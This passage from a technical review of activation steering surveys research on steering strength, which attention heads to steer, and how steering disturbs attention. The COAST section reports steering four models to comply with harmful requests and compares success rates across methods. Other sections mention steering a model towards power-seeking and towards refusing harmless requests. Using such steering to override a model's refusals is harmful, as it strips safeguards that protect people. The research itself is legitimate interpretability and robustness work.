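| 3 | 33% | 66% | 1% | 99% |
| 4 | 15% | 84% | <1% | >99% |

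The combined probability of the joy words never falls, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this holds for the target concept in general in their model. The problem at high strengths is that one word dominates. The useful strengths, around 1 to 2 in this example, make the concept likely while leaving the model several words to choose from. The peaks also move with the context, so the best strength can differ between prompts.

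They also derive how steering affects cross-entropy. When α is near zero, the increase is proportional to α², so a weak push raises cross-entropy very little, but the increase grows quickly as the push gets stronger. The increase has no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible cross-entropy, so any small change can only raise it. This result applies to the average over ordinary text, so accuracy on a particular test can still improve, as LLaMA-7B's MMLU accuracy did under Inference-Time Intervention.

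In a real transformer, cross-entropy levels off at a high value as the added vector grows. The model rescales the residual stream, so a very large vector outweighs everything else in it, and the predictions stop depending on the prompt. The recycling answer that Izawa and colleagues steered until it was mostly the word "like" seems to be an example of one token dominating the predictions.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked these predictions on eleven language models by steering the residual stream towards twelve concepts. As steering strength increased, the next-token probabilities of most words related to the concept rose and then fell, while a few rose throughout. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text followed the predicted curve. A judge model's estimate of how often the concept appeared rose along an S-shaped curve in most cases. At certain strengths, a punctuation mark became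 the most likely token, and the text broke down without expressing the concept.

They recommend first finding the largest strength at which the model hasn't clearly broken down, then searching below it for the strength that expresses the concept most while keeping the rise in cross-entropy within a chosen limit. This still involves a search, but over a much smaller range.

The number of heads is not a variable in the theory. Constant pushes at several heads in one layer add up to a single vector, so if the theory holds for that vector, it doesn't matter how many heads contributed to it. The theory applies less directly to heads spread over several layers, because pushes in earlier layers change the activations that later pushes act on.

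Steering strength affects accuracy even when the choice of heads is fixed. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) steered chosen heads in three models that answer questions about images: one head in Gemma, seven in Ministral and twelve in InternVL. Across 33 strengths from 0 to 8, weak steering had little effect, and strong steering lowered accuracy in every model except Gemma. The best strength on average was 2.75. When the same heads received a plain shift instead, no single strength suited all models and datasets. Strong steering may have been less harmful in Gemma partly because only one head was steered, which would keep the total change small, but the models differ in many other ways.

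### COAST: steering around busy directions

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, estimate the cost of a direction from the model's activations instead of its predictions. Their method, COAST, tries to reach the target while disturbing other features as little as possible. If steering moves an activation from $h$ to $x$, its component along some other feature $f$ changes by $f \cdot (x-h)$. Squaring this change and averaging over all such features gives what they call collateral damage:

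$$(x-h)^\top\, \Sigma\, (x-h)$$

Nobody can list every feature in a model, so the matrix $\Sigma$ is estimated by running the model on ordinary text and averaging $hh^\top$ over the activations. Changes along directions in which the activations are usually large then count as more disruptive. The estimate also accounts for features that tend to be active together.

COAST looks for the $x$ with the least collateral damage under two conditions:

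$$\|x\| = \|h\| = 1, \qquad d \cdot x = \alpha$$

Here $d$ is the target direction, also of length one, and α is the cosine similarity that the new activation should have with it. The method restores the activation's original length afterwards. The conditions fix the activation's length and its alignment with the target, so we can only choose how the rest of the activation changes.

Suppose an activation has three numbers, the target direction lies along the first, and a change to the second counts ten times as much toward collateral damage as an equal change to either of the others. Let the activation be $h = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$ and the desired alignment be 0.6. The shortest rotation shrinks the second and third numbers in proportion and gives $(0.6, 0.48, 0.64)$, with a collateral damage of 0.53. Keeping the second number fixed and shrinking only the third gives about $(0.6, 0.6, 0.53)$. This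 moves the activation slightly further but lowers the damage to 0.43.

The shortest rotation is itself a steering method, called Slerp. COAST starts from Slerp's result and improves it in small steps that keep both conditions satisfied. If COAST penalizes movement in every direction equally, the two methods give the same result. In the experiments, COAST slowed the models by 0.9% to 4.0%.

Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST by steering four models to comply with harmful requests and measuring their accuracy on six short benchmarks. ActAdd, the usual method of adding a fixed vector, reached a 30–40% success rate in Gemma-2-9B only by losing 10–20% of benchmark performance. At equal success rates, COAST was up to 20% more accurate than ActAdd. Angular Steering, which rotates activations within a fixed plane, preserved accuracy but had much less effect. COAST's success rate was up to 30% higher.

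Against Slerp, COAST made little difference. These are averages over a range of steering strengths:

| Model | Success rate, Slerp → COAST | Accuracy, Slerp → COAST |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% → 52.1% | 66.0% → 65.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% → 54.8% | 60.1% → 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6% → 6.9% | 71.4% → 71.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3% → 19.5% | 71.9% → 72.2% |

Most of COAST's advantage over ActAdd therefore probably comes from rotating the activation without changing its length, which Slerp also does. Weighting the directions adds at most about two points. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that COAST falls slightly behind Slerp in some cases because its search steps are too large. Even so, the results support controlling the activation's length more strongly than they support avoiding busy directions.

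They also found that accuracy fell as collateral damage rose in Qwen2.5-14B, with a correlation stronger than −0.9 on each benchmark. But the points came from different methods at different strengths, and stronger steering raises the damage and lowers accuracy in any direction. A better test would compare directions at a single strength. Assuming that steering along seldom-used directions does little damage is also risky, because a large push along them may put the model in a state that ordinary text never produces.

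### ChainSearch: more heads at a fixed total

*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies that separate the number of heads from the total strength of the intervention. It introduced the ChainSearch task, in which a model gets six numbers and a target and must combine some of the numbers to reach the target. For instance, it can make 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 by multiplying 10 by 50 and subtracting 75. If the model reaches a dead end, it can write a special token and return to an earlier state.

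Nwadike and colleagues trained a model with only 3 million parameters on this task, and it solved 71% of the test problems. Given the model's activations from the end of one successful and one failed attempt, a probe could pick out the successful one about 94% of the time.

They then tried to make the model solve more problems by steering its heads along three kinds of direction: the probe's weights, a difference of averages, and a vector trained to make correct answers more likely. They varied the number of heads, up to all 22 available, and either applied the full strength to every head or divided a fixed total strength among them. For each setting, they compared the model's results on the same 256 problems with and without steering.

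No setting helped consistently, and none corrected more than five wrong answers. Steering with the difference of averages corrected five and spoiled four right answers, while steering with the trained vector corrected five and spoiled three. Steering all 22 heads along the probe's directions corrected three and spoiled seven. If the 256 problems were typical, the model got about 74 wrong without steering, so even the best result was a very small improvement.

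More frequent steering changed more answers, mostly for the worse. The interventions altered the length of the model's attempts and how often it backtracked, but they didn't make it reason better.

This design is right for separating the number of heads from the strength of the intervention, but it can't show which matters more here. No setting worked, so there was no improvement that a narrow or broad intervention could achieve with fewer side effects. The results suggest that adding heads won't make an unhelpful direction work, even one that a probe can easily detect. Larger models may behave differently, and success at arithmetic search may be harder to steer than a persona because each problem calls for different steps.

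### Steering fewer tokens

An intervention can also target fewer tokens instead of fewer heads. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) intervene at one layer, adding a steering vector to the residual stream at each token with probability $p$. The vector comes from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many simpler features.

In Llama-3.1-8B, steering half the tokens kept more than 95% of the reduction in toxicity that came from steering all of them. Making the text express fear or sadness required steering more tokens, with 70% keeping over 75% of the effect. In Gemma-2 2B, steering a larger share of tokens steadily increased both perplexity and repetition.

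But steering half the tokens at the same strength also halves the total dose of steering. If steering every token had already reached the flat top of the S-shaped curve, a smaller dose would lose little of the effect. Eshraghi and colleagues found that the best strength rises as the share of tokens falls, as one would expect if the model responded mainly to the total dose.

To test whether skipping tokens helps in itself, one would compare steering half the tokens at full strength with steering all of them at half strength. The average strength is the same in both cases. If side effects grow with the square of the strength, each token steered at full strength adds four times as much as one steered at half strength, so steering half the tokens should double the total. However, the model may partly recover on unsteered tokens, which this simple formula leaves out.

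The choice of which tokens to steer also made a difference. A second version, which used a single draw to decide whether to steer all of the first 32 or 64 tokens, had less effect at the same $p$. For fear in Llama, the token-by-token version with $p = 0.5$ raised the emotion's probability about twice as much as the 32-token version. However, the two versions steer different numbers of tokens, so the difference may reflect the total amount of steering as well as its position.

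### One vector, four tasks

These arguments assume that increasing a vector's strength produces more of the same behaviour. Hewitt (2026) shows in a note, *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, that this assumption can fail. Hewitt trained a single steering vector that produces four different behaviours, including writing with negative sentiment, when applied at four different strengths. Each strength steers the model towards only one of them.

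In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer towards a different task. Their sum steers towards a third, unrelated one.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents each concept as a direction. A common version also claims that a longer vector means a stronger presence of the concept, and that adding two vectors combines their concepts. Hewitt's experiments provide counterexamples to both of these claims. The behaviour that steering produces depends on the vector's length as well as its direction, because later layers can respond quite differently to a short vector and a long one.

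A mild form of this appears even in the simplified theory of steering strength. In the joy example, the most likely word is "glad" at a strength of 2 and "ecstatic" at 3. Both words still express joy, whereas Hewitt's tasks are unrelated to one another.

One objection is that these vectors are artificial, because Hewitt searched for vectors with this property and a difference of averages may never have it by accident. Hewitt replies that averages of activations are odd objects too, and that trained vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text. Anyone who thinks some vectors are more natural should define what that means. Hewitt also accepts that models may use some directions linearly.

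The results of Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest that differences of averages usually behave roughly like a dial, since the target concept mostly became more common as the strength rose. Hewitt's note therefore shows only that researchers have to check whether an ordinary steering vector changes its meaning with strength. They also have to check what happens when they add heads, because if the sum of two vectors can do something that neither does alone, a set of heads may not simply combine the effects of its members. Matching two interventions by total length doesn't guarantee that they push the model towards the same behaviour.

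### The reply from the comparison of sites

The three heads that Izawa and colleagues selected did best in most conditions. The comparison covered each steering site's whole trade-off curve, so differences in strength don't explain this result. Steering the whole attention block also didn't push irrelevant heads too hard, because it pushed each head in proportion to that head's own persona vector, so heads that hardly respond to the persona hardly moved.

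Selecting heads changed the direction of the combined push, which differs from the persona vector of the whole block. Adding the same combined push to the residual stream after the attention block would work just as well. The comparison is therefore good evidence that selecting heads can yield a better steering vector, but it doesn't show that the number of heads matters apart from its effect on that vector. Wang and Veitch's trained edits at random heads raise the possibility that one can also find a good direction without knowing which heads normally produce the behaviour.

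Izawa and colleagues describe their work as a study of where to steer, separate from how and when. They didn't combine head selection with rotation or with a strength that varies from token to token. Such methods might remove much of the damage from broad steering, which would also remove much of the advantage of selecting heads. Alternatively, combining them with head selection might work better than either alone.

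## Whether the selected heads are special

Steering only a few heads makes sense if those heads matter more to the behaviour than the others. Researchers rank heads in several ways, and the rankings often differ. In some experiments, heads picked at random have worked as well as the top-ranked ones.

### What each ranking measures

Inference-Time Intervention ranks heads by probe accuracy, so a head can rank highly even if the rest of the model does not use the information in that head's activations.

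Patching measures a head's effect on the output instead. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, use pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "Talk in prose. What is time?" and "Talk in verse. What is time?", and record the model's answer to each. They then run the model on the prose prompt again, but replace one head's output with the output it had under the verse prompt. The head's score is

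$$\ln p(\text{verse answer}) - \ln p(\text{prose answer})$$

where both probabilities come from the patched run. A high score means that this one head can move the model a good way from prose towards verse. Because the score covers the whole answer, the method can find heads for qualities like style that don't show in any single word.

Patching needs a separate run for every head. Attribution patching uses less compute because it estimates all the scores at once from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each head. A third method, the knockout, scores each head by the effect of replacing its output with zeros.

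Another way to select heads is through training. *LOFIT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) multiplies each number in a head's output by $1 + A$ and trains the values of $A$ on examples of the task, with a penalty that pushes them towards zero. It ranks heads by how large their $A$ values end up, then discards these values and trains a constant vector for each selected head.

Rankings based on the words a head promotes, such as the one in *Head Pursuit*, find only heads that act on the output directly. A head that passes information to later heads may get a low score even if it is important.

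Suppose two heads carry the same information, and later layers need it from only one. Probes will rank both highly. Knocking out the heads one at a time will give both low scores, because the other head still supplies the information. Learned selection may keep whichever is slightly more useful and shrink the other's values to zero.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues compared several ways of ranking heads on three tasks, which were making a model refuse harmless requests, making it less sycophantic, and making it answer in verse. They used three models of 10 to 14 billion parameters, three steering methods, ten strengths and twelve proportions of heads, from 1% to 100%. An answer counted as a success only if a judge model gave it full marks for the target behaviour, relevance and fluency. Averaged over all settings, the success rate was 40% for both patching and attribution patching, 34% for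 probes, 27% for random heads and 26% for knockouts.

These averages include many settings that nobody would choose in practice. The results for Qwen-14B look different if one takes the best strength for each share of heads. These are the success rates with differences of averages as the steering vectors:

| Heads steered | Refusal: patching | Refusal: probes | Refusal: random | Verse: patching | Verse: probes | Verse: random |
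|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 56% | 68% | 46% | 36% | 0% |
| 10% | 88% | 34% | 94% | 82% | 44% | 82% |
| 50% | 88% | 86% | 90% | 98% | 94% | 98% |
| All | 94% | 94% | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When 5% of the heads were steered, choosing them by patching worked clearly better than choosing them at random. At 10%, random heads did at least as well, though they usually needed a higher strength. Steering all the heads worked best, but only at low strengths. For refusal, steering all the heads succeeded on 94% of prompts at a strength of 1 and on 6% at a strength of 2, whereas steering the top 5% by patching succeeded on at least 80% at all strengths from 5 to 9. In this model, selection mainly made it easier to find a strength that worked.

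Random heads also gave erratic results. For verse, intervening on a random 5% of the heads never succeeded, while intervening on a random 6% succeeded 98% of the time, probably because the larger set was drawn separately and happened to include useful heads. A single random set is therefore a poor control.

### Trained edits at random heads

Wang and Veitch's first result seemed to favour selecting heads by probe accuracy. They used Inference-Time Intervention to steer Alpaca-7B towards truthful answers, intervening on the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. They repeated this with 16 random sets of 16 heads, trying a range of strengths for each set. Intervening on the selected heads gave a far higher product of truthfulness and informativeness (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Many of the random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

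However, the ranking and the steering vectors come from the same activations, which weakens the comparison. If a head's activations hardly differ between true and false answers, its probe will be inaccurate and its difference of averages will be mostly noise. Steering that head fails because the vector is bad, and a better vector at the same head might have worked. The same problem may affect CREST's control, where steering the heads with the least accurate probes did little.

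To find out what each set of heads could do at best, Wang and Veitch trained the edits. They used 6,560 pairs of a true and a false answer to the same question, and minimised

$$\left(\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}(\text{true})}{p_{\text{old}}(\text{true})} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}(\text{false})}{p_{\text{old}}(\text{false})} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

The difference between the two logarithms measures how much the edit favours the true answer over the false one. Training moves this difference towards a fixed target, $1/(2\tau)$, and no further, which should limit changes to the rest of the model's behaviour. They tried values of $\tau$ from 0.1 to 0.5, giving targets from 5 nats down to 1.

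In each layer, the edit adds a vector to the residual stream:

$$x'_{\text{edited}} = x' + (a \cdot r)\sum_h W_O^h\, b^h$$

Here $r$ is the joined output of all the layer's heads, and training finds the vectors $a$ and $b^h$. The vectors $b^h$ set the direction of the edit, as $\theta^h$ does in ordinary steering, and $a \cdot r$ sets its strength for each token. Wang and Veitch confine an edit to certain heads by setting $b^h$ to zero for all the others.

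Trained edits across all layers, with no restriction on the heads, gave a nearly perfect trade-off between truthful and informative answers, far better than Inference-Time Intervention. Li and colleagues had found that steering all heads worked less well than steering a selected few. The success of the trained edits suggests that the problem was Li and colleagues' steering vectors, not the number of heads.

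Edits confined to the 16 selected heads did about as well as the unrestricted ones. But when Wang and Veitch trained edits at the same random sets of heads that had failed earlier, those edits were often just as good. The success of edits at the selected heads is therefore weaker evidence that truthfulness depends on those heads than it would be alone.

Training at 16 heads might allow enough freedom to produce any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch also drew 24 single heads at random and trained an edit at each. The edits at five of these heads matched the unrestricted edits, and none of the five heads had high probe accuracy. If that proportion holds for the whole model, about 200 of its 1,024 heads would each be enough on its own, though with only 24 draws the true number could be between about 100 and 400. The same proportion would explain why random sets of 16 heads did so well, since about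 98% of them would contain at least one such head.

The single-head edits are only partly restricted to one head. The restriction applies to $b^h$, which determines where the edit enters the stream, but not to $a$, which reads the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. The strength of an edit at one random head can therefore depend on the outputs of the other heads. Restricting $a$ to the same head would be a stricter test. The experiment also covers only one model and one behaviour, and most of the single heads did not match the unrestricted edits, so the choice of head does make some difference.

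Trained edits at the selected heads did slightly better than edits at random heads only on multiple-choice questions, which test whether the model gives a true answer a higher probability than a false one. Wang and Veitch suggest that the selected heads may have more to do with the model's knowledge than with the text it generates, but they say this isn't rigorous evidence that knowledge is located there.

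### From a successful edit to a location

Researchers often use edits to argue that a behaviour is located in certain heads. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A ranking picks out certain heads for a behaviour.
2. Editing those heads changes the behaviour as expected.
3. If editing some heads changes a behaviour as expected, the model produces the behaviour there and not elsewhere.
4. So the model produces the behaviour in the selected heads.

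In Alpaca, the first two statements are true. The third is false because it would mean that truthfulness is located only in the selected heads and also only in each of five other heads, which is contradictory.

It fails because later layers receive only the running total in the residual stream. If a certain vector makes those layers produce truthful answers, it will do so whichever head in the layer adds it, as long as that head's output matrix can produce something close enough to the vector. A successful edit therefore shows that later layers respond to the vector, but not where such a vector normally comes from.

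The argument could be repaired by requiring more than a successful edit. Requiring the edit to be very small doesn't help, since an edit at a single random head can succeed. Requiring edits at random heads to fail is better, but in Alpaca they failed only with simple vectors. The strongest requirement is that removing the selected heads also removes the behaviour. Edits can't establish this, because they add something to the model rather than remove it. Wang and Veitch point out that monitoring a model's truthfulness through a few heads requires this kind of evidence, because changes elsewhere in the model can also alter its truthfulness.

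Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had made a similar point about facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, which studied feed-forward layers instead of attention heads. To locate a fact such as "Paris is in France", they added noise to the model's representation of "Paris", which made "France" unlikely. Then they restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much of the probability of "France" came back. Researchers had used this technique, called causal tracing, to choose which layers to edit when changing a fact.

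For 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, they compared the tracing results with how well an editing method called ROME could replace each fact with a false one. If facts are easiest to edit where the model stores them, the two should be correlated. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

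One reason is that ROME achieved on average more than 96% of the largest possible change at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing results to predict. However, they found the same lack of connection with other editing methods, measures and models. Tracing results and editing success did become related when they changed the editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

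They conclude that a successful edit doesn't show whether stronger localisation leads to better edits, whether the edited place is necessary, or whether it is the best place to edit.

### Controls in which random heads failed

Random heads have done much worse than selected ones in two studies of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used pictures that contradict common knowledge. One shows a wolf howling at the sun, and the model has to complete "The wolf is howling at the". The models chose "moon" when given only the text, but usually preferred "sun" when also given the picture.

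Ortu and colleagues ranked heads by whether their outputs favoured the word that matched the picture or the word that matched common knowledge. At the last token, they multiplied attention to the image by $1 - \lambda$ in heads that favoured the picture, and attention to the text by $1 + \lambda$ in heads that favoured common knowledge. With $\lambda$ at 3, intervening on 20 heads of each kind worked best. In LLaVA-NeXT, this raised the share of cases in which the model preferred the common-knowledge word from 27% to 74%. The same intervention on 100 random heads made no substantial difference at any strength.

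The selected heads were mostly in the last layers, while the random ones could come from any layer, so layer may explain part of the difference in their effects. The side effects were also probably larger than one test suggests. That test used a $\lambda$ of 1, which removes the picture-favouring heads' attention to the image, and accuracy on general questions about pictures stayed at 84% in one model and 87% in the other. The main results used a $\lambda$ of 3, which multiplies that attention by −2. At that setting, the common-knowledge word fell from an average of third place among LLaVA-NeXT's likely next tokens to 31st. It was usually likelier than the rival word, but many other words had become likelier than either.

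The second study, *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (November 2026), used patching to find heads that help models predict whether one object is left of, above or in front of another. The researchers used pairs of pictures in which two objects swap places, and copied one head's output from the model's run on the first picture into its run on the second. Suppose the model's score for "left" minus its score for "right" is 4 with the first picture and −4 with the second. If copying one head's output raises the second difference to −2, that head has recovered 2 of the 8 points, or 25%.

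They then replaced the outputs of the top-ranked heads with averages. In the typical case, replacing one head in Gemma, seven in Ministral or twelve in InternVL removed at least 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. When they replaced heads in random order, this took 91, 208 and 576 heads respectively. The top-ranked heads are therefore necessary in a sense that Wang and Veitch's edits could not test, but they are not sufficient. When the researchers replaced all the other heads instead, the ability disappeared, and restoring even half of it took about 70% or more of the heads.

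To steer a head, they amplified its deviation from its average output $\mu$ along the direction $v$ that separates opposite answers:

$$r \;\rightarrow\; r + \alpha\,\bigl((r-\mu)\cdot v\bigr)\,v$$

As a control, they steered equal numbers of random heads in the same way. The table shows changes in percentage points. For general questions, it gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over three sets of questions for the selected heads:

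| Model and number of heads | Spatial accuracy: selected | Spatial accuracy: random | General questions: selected | General questions: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 1 | +7.9 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Ministral, 7 | +6.5 | −0.4 | −1.2 | +0.1 |
| InternVL, 12 | +1.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 | −0.1 |

The average losses on general tests are small, and the researchers conclude that their method doesn't harm general performance. But the largest single loss was 4.4 points in InternVL and 4.0 in Ministral, while steering random heads caused almost none. The heads that help with spatial questions evidently affect other tasks too. Steering a larger set of heads in Gemma increased the gain in spatial accuracy to 13.3 points, but lowered the score on one of the general tests by 2.5 points.

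The random heads may have been at a disadvantage, because the researchers had tuned the steering strength for the selected ones. This type of steering also amplifies what a head already contains, so it has nothing useful to amplify in a head whose output doesn't vary with the objects' positions. The control shows that most heads don't carry the spatial signal, but it doesn't show that adding a different vector at those heads would fail. The researchers also argue for choosing heads by patching rather than by probes, but their control used random heads, not probe-selected ones.

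### Two separate sets of heads for one task

Even when selection works, it may find only one of several good sets of heads. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied how models close brackets in code. After "print(str(str(123", a model should write three closing brackets, which its vocabulary contains as a single token. GPT-2 XL failed every time the code needed three or four closing brackets.

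Rai and colleagues checked which of the four possible tokens, from one bracket to four, each head's output favoured. Most heads that did well were reliable for only one of the four cases. But one head in CodeLlama-7b was almost always right in all four, while the model as a whole was right 96% of the time. Rai and colleagues suggest that models fail at this task because many unreliable heads outweigh a few reliable ones. Multiplying the outputs of GPT-2 XL's ten most reliable heads by a fixed factor between 1.1 and 2 raised its accuracy from 0% to about 100%.

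They compared this ranking with one based on patching. In each of five models, they took the smallest group of heads from their own ranking that gave near-perfect accuracy. Between 20% and 100% of that group, depending on the model, was also in the patching ranking's top 60. In Pythia-6.9b, the top five heads in the two rankings had only one in common. Boosting that head alone didn't help, but boosting the other four from either ranking raised accuracy to about 100%.

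So at least two sets of four heads, with no heads in common, can fix the same error in the same model, which means neither set is the only place where the model can do the task. This supports Wang and Veitch's conclusion without relying on trained edits, because multiplying a head's output only amplifies what the head already produces. But both sets were found by careful ranking, so they don't show that any four heads would work.

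The same experiments show that a head can be important to a task but harmful to boost. In GPT-2 Medium, accuracy was about 100% when Rai and colleagues boosted the ten most reliable heads. It fell to 4% when they also boosted five heads that patching had identified at earlier tokens, and to nearly zero with ten such heads. The added heads pass information to later heads and don't act directly on the model's output. Boosting them probably gave the later heads inputs outside their usual range.

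Boosting the top 20 heads had little effect on two of three models' scores on HumanEval, a test of general programming. CodeLlama's score fell from 30.5% to 29.9% and Pythia's rose from 10.4% to 11.0%, a change of one problem each if the test had its usual 164 problems. Llama 2's score rose from 11.6% to 17.1%. Boosting up to 60 heads lowered CodeLlama's and Pythia's scores by 1 to 1.5 points.

### Simple pushes and trained edits

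These results fit together if selection matters most when an intervention depends on what the head already contains. Amplifying a head's signal works only if the head carries that signal, and a difference of averages depends on how well the head's activations separate the contrasted examples. A trained edit doesn't need to take its direction from the head's own activity, because training selects a vector by its effect on the output. The head must still be able to add that vector at a suitable point in the model, which may be why most single heads in Alpaca fell short.

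Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' experiments support this explanation. For each steering method, they made 18 comparisons across three models and three tasks, testing whether at least one of their three rankings of heads by causal effect was significantly better than probes or random heads. At least one ranking was better in 94% of comparisons when they steered with differences of averages, in 78% when they replaced a head's output with its scaled average under the contrasting prompts, and in only 44% when they used a trained method called ReFT.

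But ReFT also worked less well in general. Averaged over the models, tasks and settings, it succeeded 31% of the time with heads ranked by patching and 24% with random heads, compared with 51% and 32% for differences of averages. In one combination of model and task, it never succeeded with any heads, so selection could make no difference. The smaller advantage of selected heads under ReFT may therefore be partly due to poor training rather than good training at random heads.

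*LOFIT* gives a clearer picture, because the trained vectors there worked well. Yin and colleagues intervened on 3% of the heads in Gemma-7B and two Llama 2 models, on TruthfulQA and two reasoning tasks. Average accuracy on the same measures was:

| Intervention | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 38.5% |
| Difference of averages, probe-selected heads | 47.6% |
| Trained vectors, random heads | 69.4% |
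| Trained vectors, probe-selected heads | 71.9% |
| Trained vectors, heads chosen by training | 73.4% |

Training the vectors added 24 points when the probe ranking was held fixed. Going from random heads to the best selection added 4 points when the vectors were trained, so head selection mattered much less than the quality of the vectors.

The benefit of selecting heads also varied widely between tasks. With trained vectors, Llama 2-7B scored 58.1% on TruthfulQA using heads chosen for that task and 46.6% using random heads. Heads chosen for the other two tasks scored 45.8% and 47.1%, about the same as random heads. On one of the reasoning tasks, selected and random heads never differed by more than about two points, and random heads did slightly better in the largest model.

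The TruthfulQA result is consistent with part of what Wang and Veitch found. They also used trained edits, and random heads were often just as good as selected ones. Their selected heads kept an advantage on only one measure, multiple choice, which is how Yin and colleagues scored TruthfulQA. Yin and colleagues also had less training data, with 326 questions compared with Wang and Veitch's 6,560 answer pairs. They added a constant vector at each head, while Wang and Veitch let the strength of the edit vary with the input. Choosing good heads may help more when there is less data or the edit is less flexible.

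None of these studies settles whether trained edits at random heads do more damage than equally effective ones at selected heads. Wang and Veitch checked that answers stayed informative, but an edit could keep answers informative and still make the model worse at unrelated tasks. A better test would be to train edits at the selected heads and at many random sets of heads from the same layers, match them for their effect on the behaviour, and compare the coherence of the text and performance on other tasks. If edits at the selected heads did less harm, that would be a good reason to choose those heads, even though others can produce the same behaviour.

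## What interventions change inside the model as it writes

An edit at a single head can succeed because later layers respond to it. This response also causes the side effects, and it continues well beyond the first altered token.

### From a changed head to the next token

Suppose we steer a few heads in layer 20 of the 32-layer example model, starting at the first token of an answer. Layer 20 computes its attention weights for that token before we change the heads' outputs, so those weights stay the same. But the heads in layers 21 to 32 receive the altered residual stream, so they may attend to different tokens and pass on different information.

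The model saves each token's keys and values in the key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every later token. The example model saves 65,536 numbers per token, and steering in layer 20 can alter the 24,576 in the 12 layers above it. Steering also changes the next-token probabilities, and the model feeds the chosen token back in at layer 1.

Steering at one token therefore affects the rest of the answer through both the token the model chooses and the altered keys and values. The chosen token affects every layer when the model processes the rest of the answer, while the altered keys and values directly affect only layers 21 to 32. Both effects remain if we switch the steering off halfway through the answer. Steering heads in the last layer affects later tokens only through the chosen token, because no later layer computes keys and values from the altered residual stream.

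### Attention drawn away from the tokens a head relies on

At each step, a head usually gives most of its attention to a small part of the text. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) measured this in *Don't Lose Focus* on ordinary tasks, such as school mathematics and following instructions. In texts of about 250 tokens, they found that 80% of a head's attention went to fewer than 30 tokens, which they call the head's focus tokens.

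To study how steering redirects attention, they added the steering vector $r$ to a head's query instead of its output. With strength $\lambda$, this changes the score of token $j$ by

$$\frac{\lambda\, r\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{128}}$$

Steering changes the tokens' scores by different amounts because their keys $k_j$ differ, so some tokens gain attention at the expense of others. An equal change for every token would have no effect. Suppose a head puts 80% of its attention on its focus tokens, and steering raises the scores of all the other tokens by 0.7 relative to theirs. The other tokens' weight doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 before rescaling, so the focus tokens' share falls to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 67%.

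Luo and colleagues steered all the heads of Llama-3.1-8B towards power-seeking while the model worked on ordinary tasks. At least a tenth of a head's attention moved from its focus tokens to other tokens in 31% of the combinations of head and generation step, and at least a quarter moved in 10% of them.

The lost attention made the model's answers worse. In one problem, a pizza delivery costs 15 dollars and the task is to find the total with a tip of one fifth. The steered model wrote that it couldn't solve the problem because the cost of the pizza was not provided. At a somewhat higher strength, 11 of 100 answers wrongly described information as missing, compared with none without steering, and accuracy fell from 75% to 53%.

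The remedy of removing every part of the vector that redirects attention would also remove the steering, because redirecting attention is all this kind of steering does. When Luo and colleagues removed just the directions that account for 20% of the variation in the keys, most of the steering effect disappeared.

Their method, SKOP, removes less. It runs the unsteered model on ordinary tasks and records the difference between the key of each focus token and the keys of other tokens. For each head, it finds the few directions that account for most of these differences. If they form the columns of a matrix $U$, the new steering vector is

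$$\tilde r = r - UU^\top r$$

The new vector hardly changes the balance between focus tokens and the rest, but it can still shift attention from one focus token to another. SKOP corrects only the 20% of heads whose steering vectors would disturb that balance most, and steers the others as before. This reduced the 31% to 10%. On the 100 mathematics problems, the model only once wrongly claimed that information was missing. Accuracy was 70%, and the answers were almost as power-seeking as with ordinary steering.

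To test whether the lost attention causes the damage, Luo and colleagues split the steering vectors of those riskiest heads into the part SKOP keeps and the part it removes. They steered only these heads, this time towards truthfulness, at a single strength:

| Part of the vector applied | Truthfulness score | Accuracy on other tasks | Steps at which a head lost a tenth of its attention or more |
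|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 72.9 | – |
| Whole vector | 54.5 | 43.8 | 48.2% |
| Part that SKOP keeps | 53.5 | 66.9 | 11.8% |
| Part that SKOP removes | 47.8 | 54.5 | 33.4% |
| Removed part, scaled to the length of the kept part | 52.3 | 28.2 | 56.5% |

The kept part produced most of the gain in truthfulness and about a fifth of the damage. Across the four steered versions, accuracy fell steadily as heads lost more attention. This is good evidence that the two are connected, although the removed directions may also do harm in other ways.

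The problem is worse in long texts. When the model had to find a fact hidden in a text of 16,000 tokens, it succeeded 97.8% of the time without steering, 72.6% with ordinary query steering and 88.2% with SKOP. A long text contains many more unimportant tokens, so small gains in attention to each can add up to a large total loss. But this test covered only one model and one simple steering target, which was to put the answer in quotation marks.

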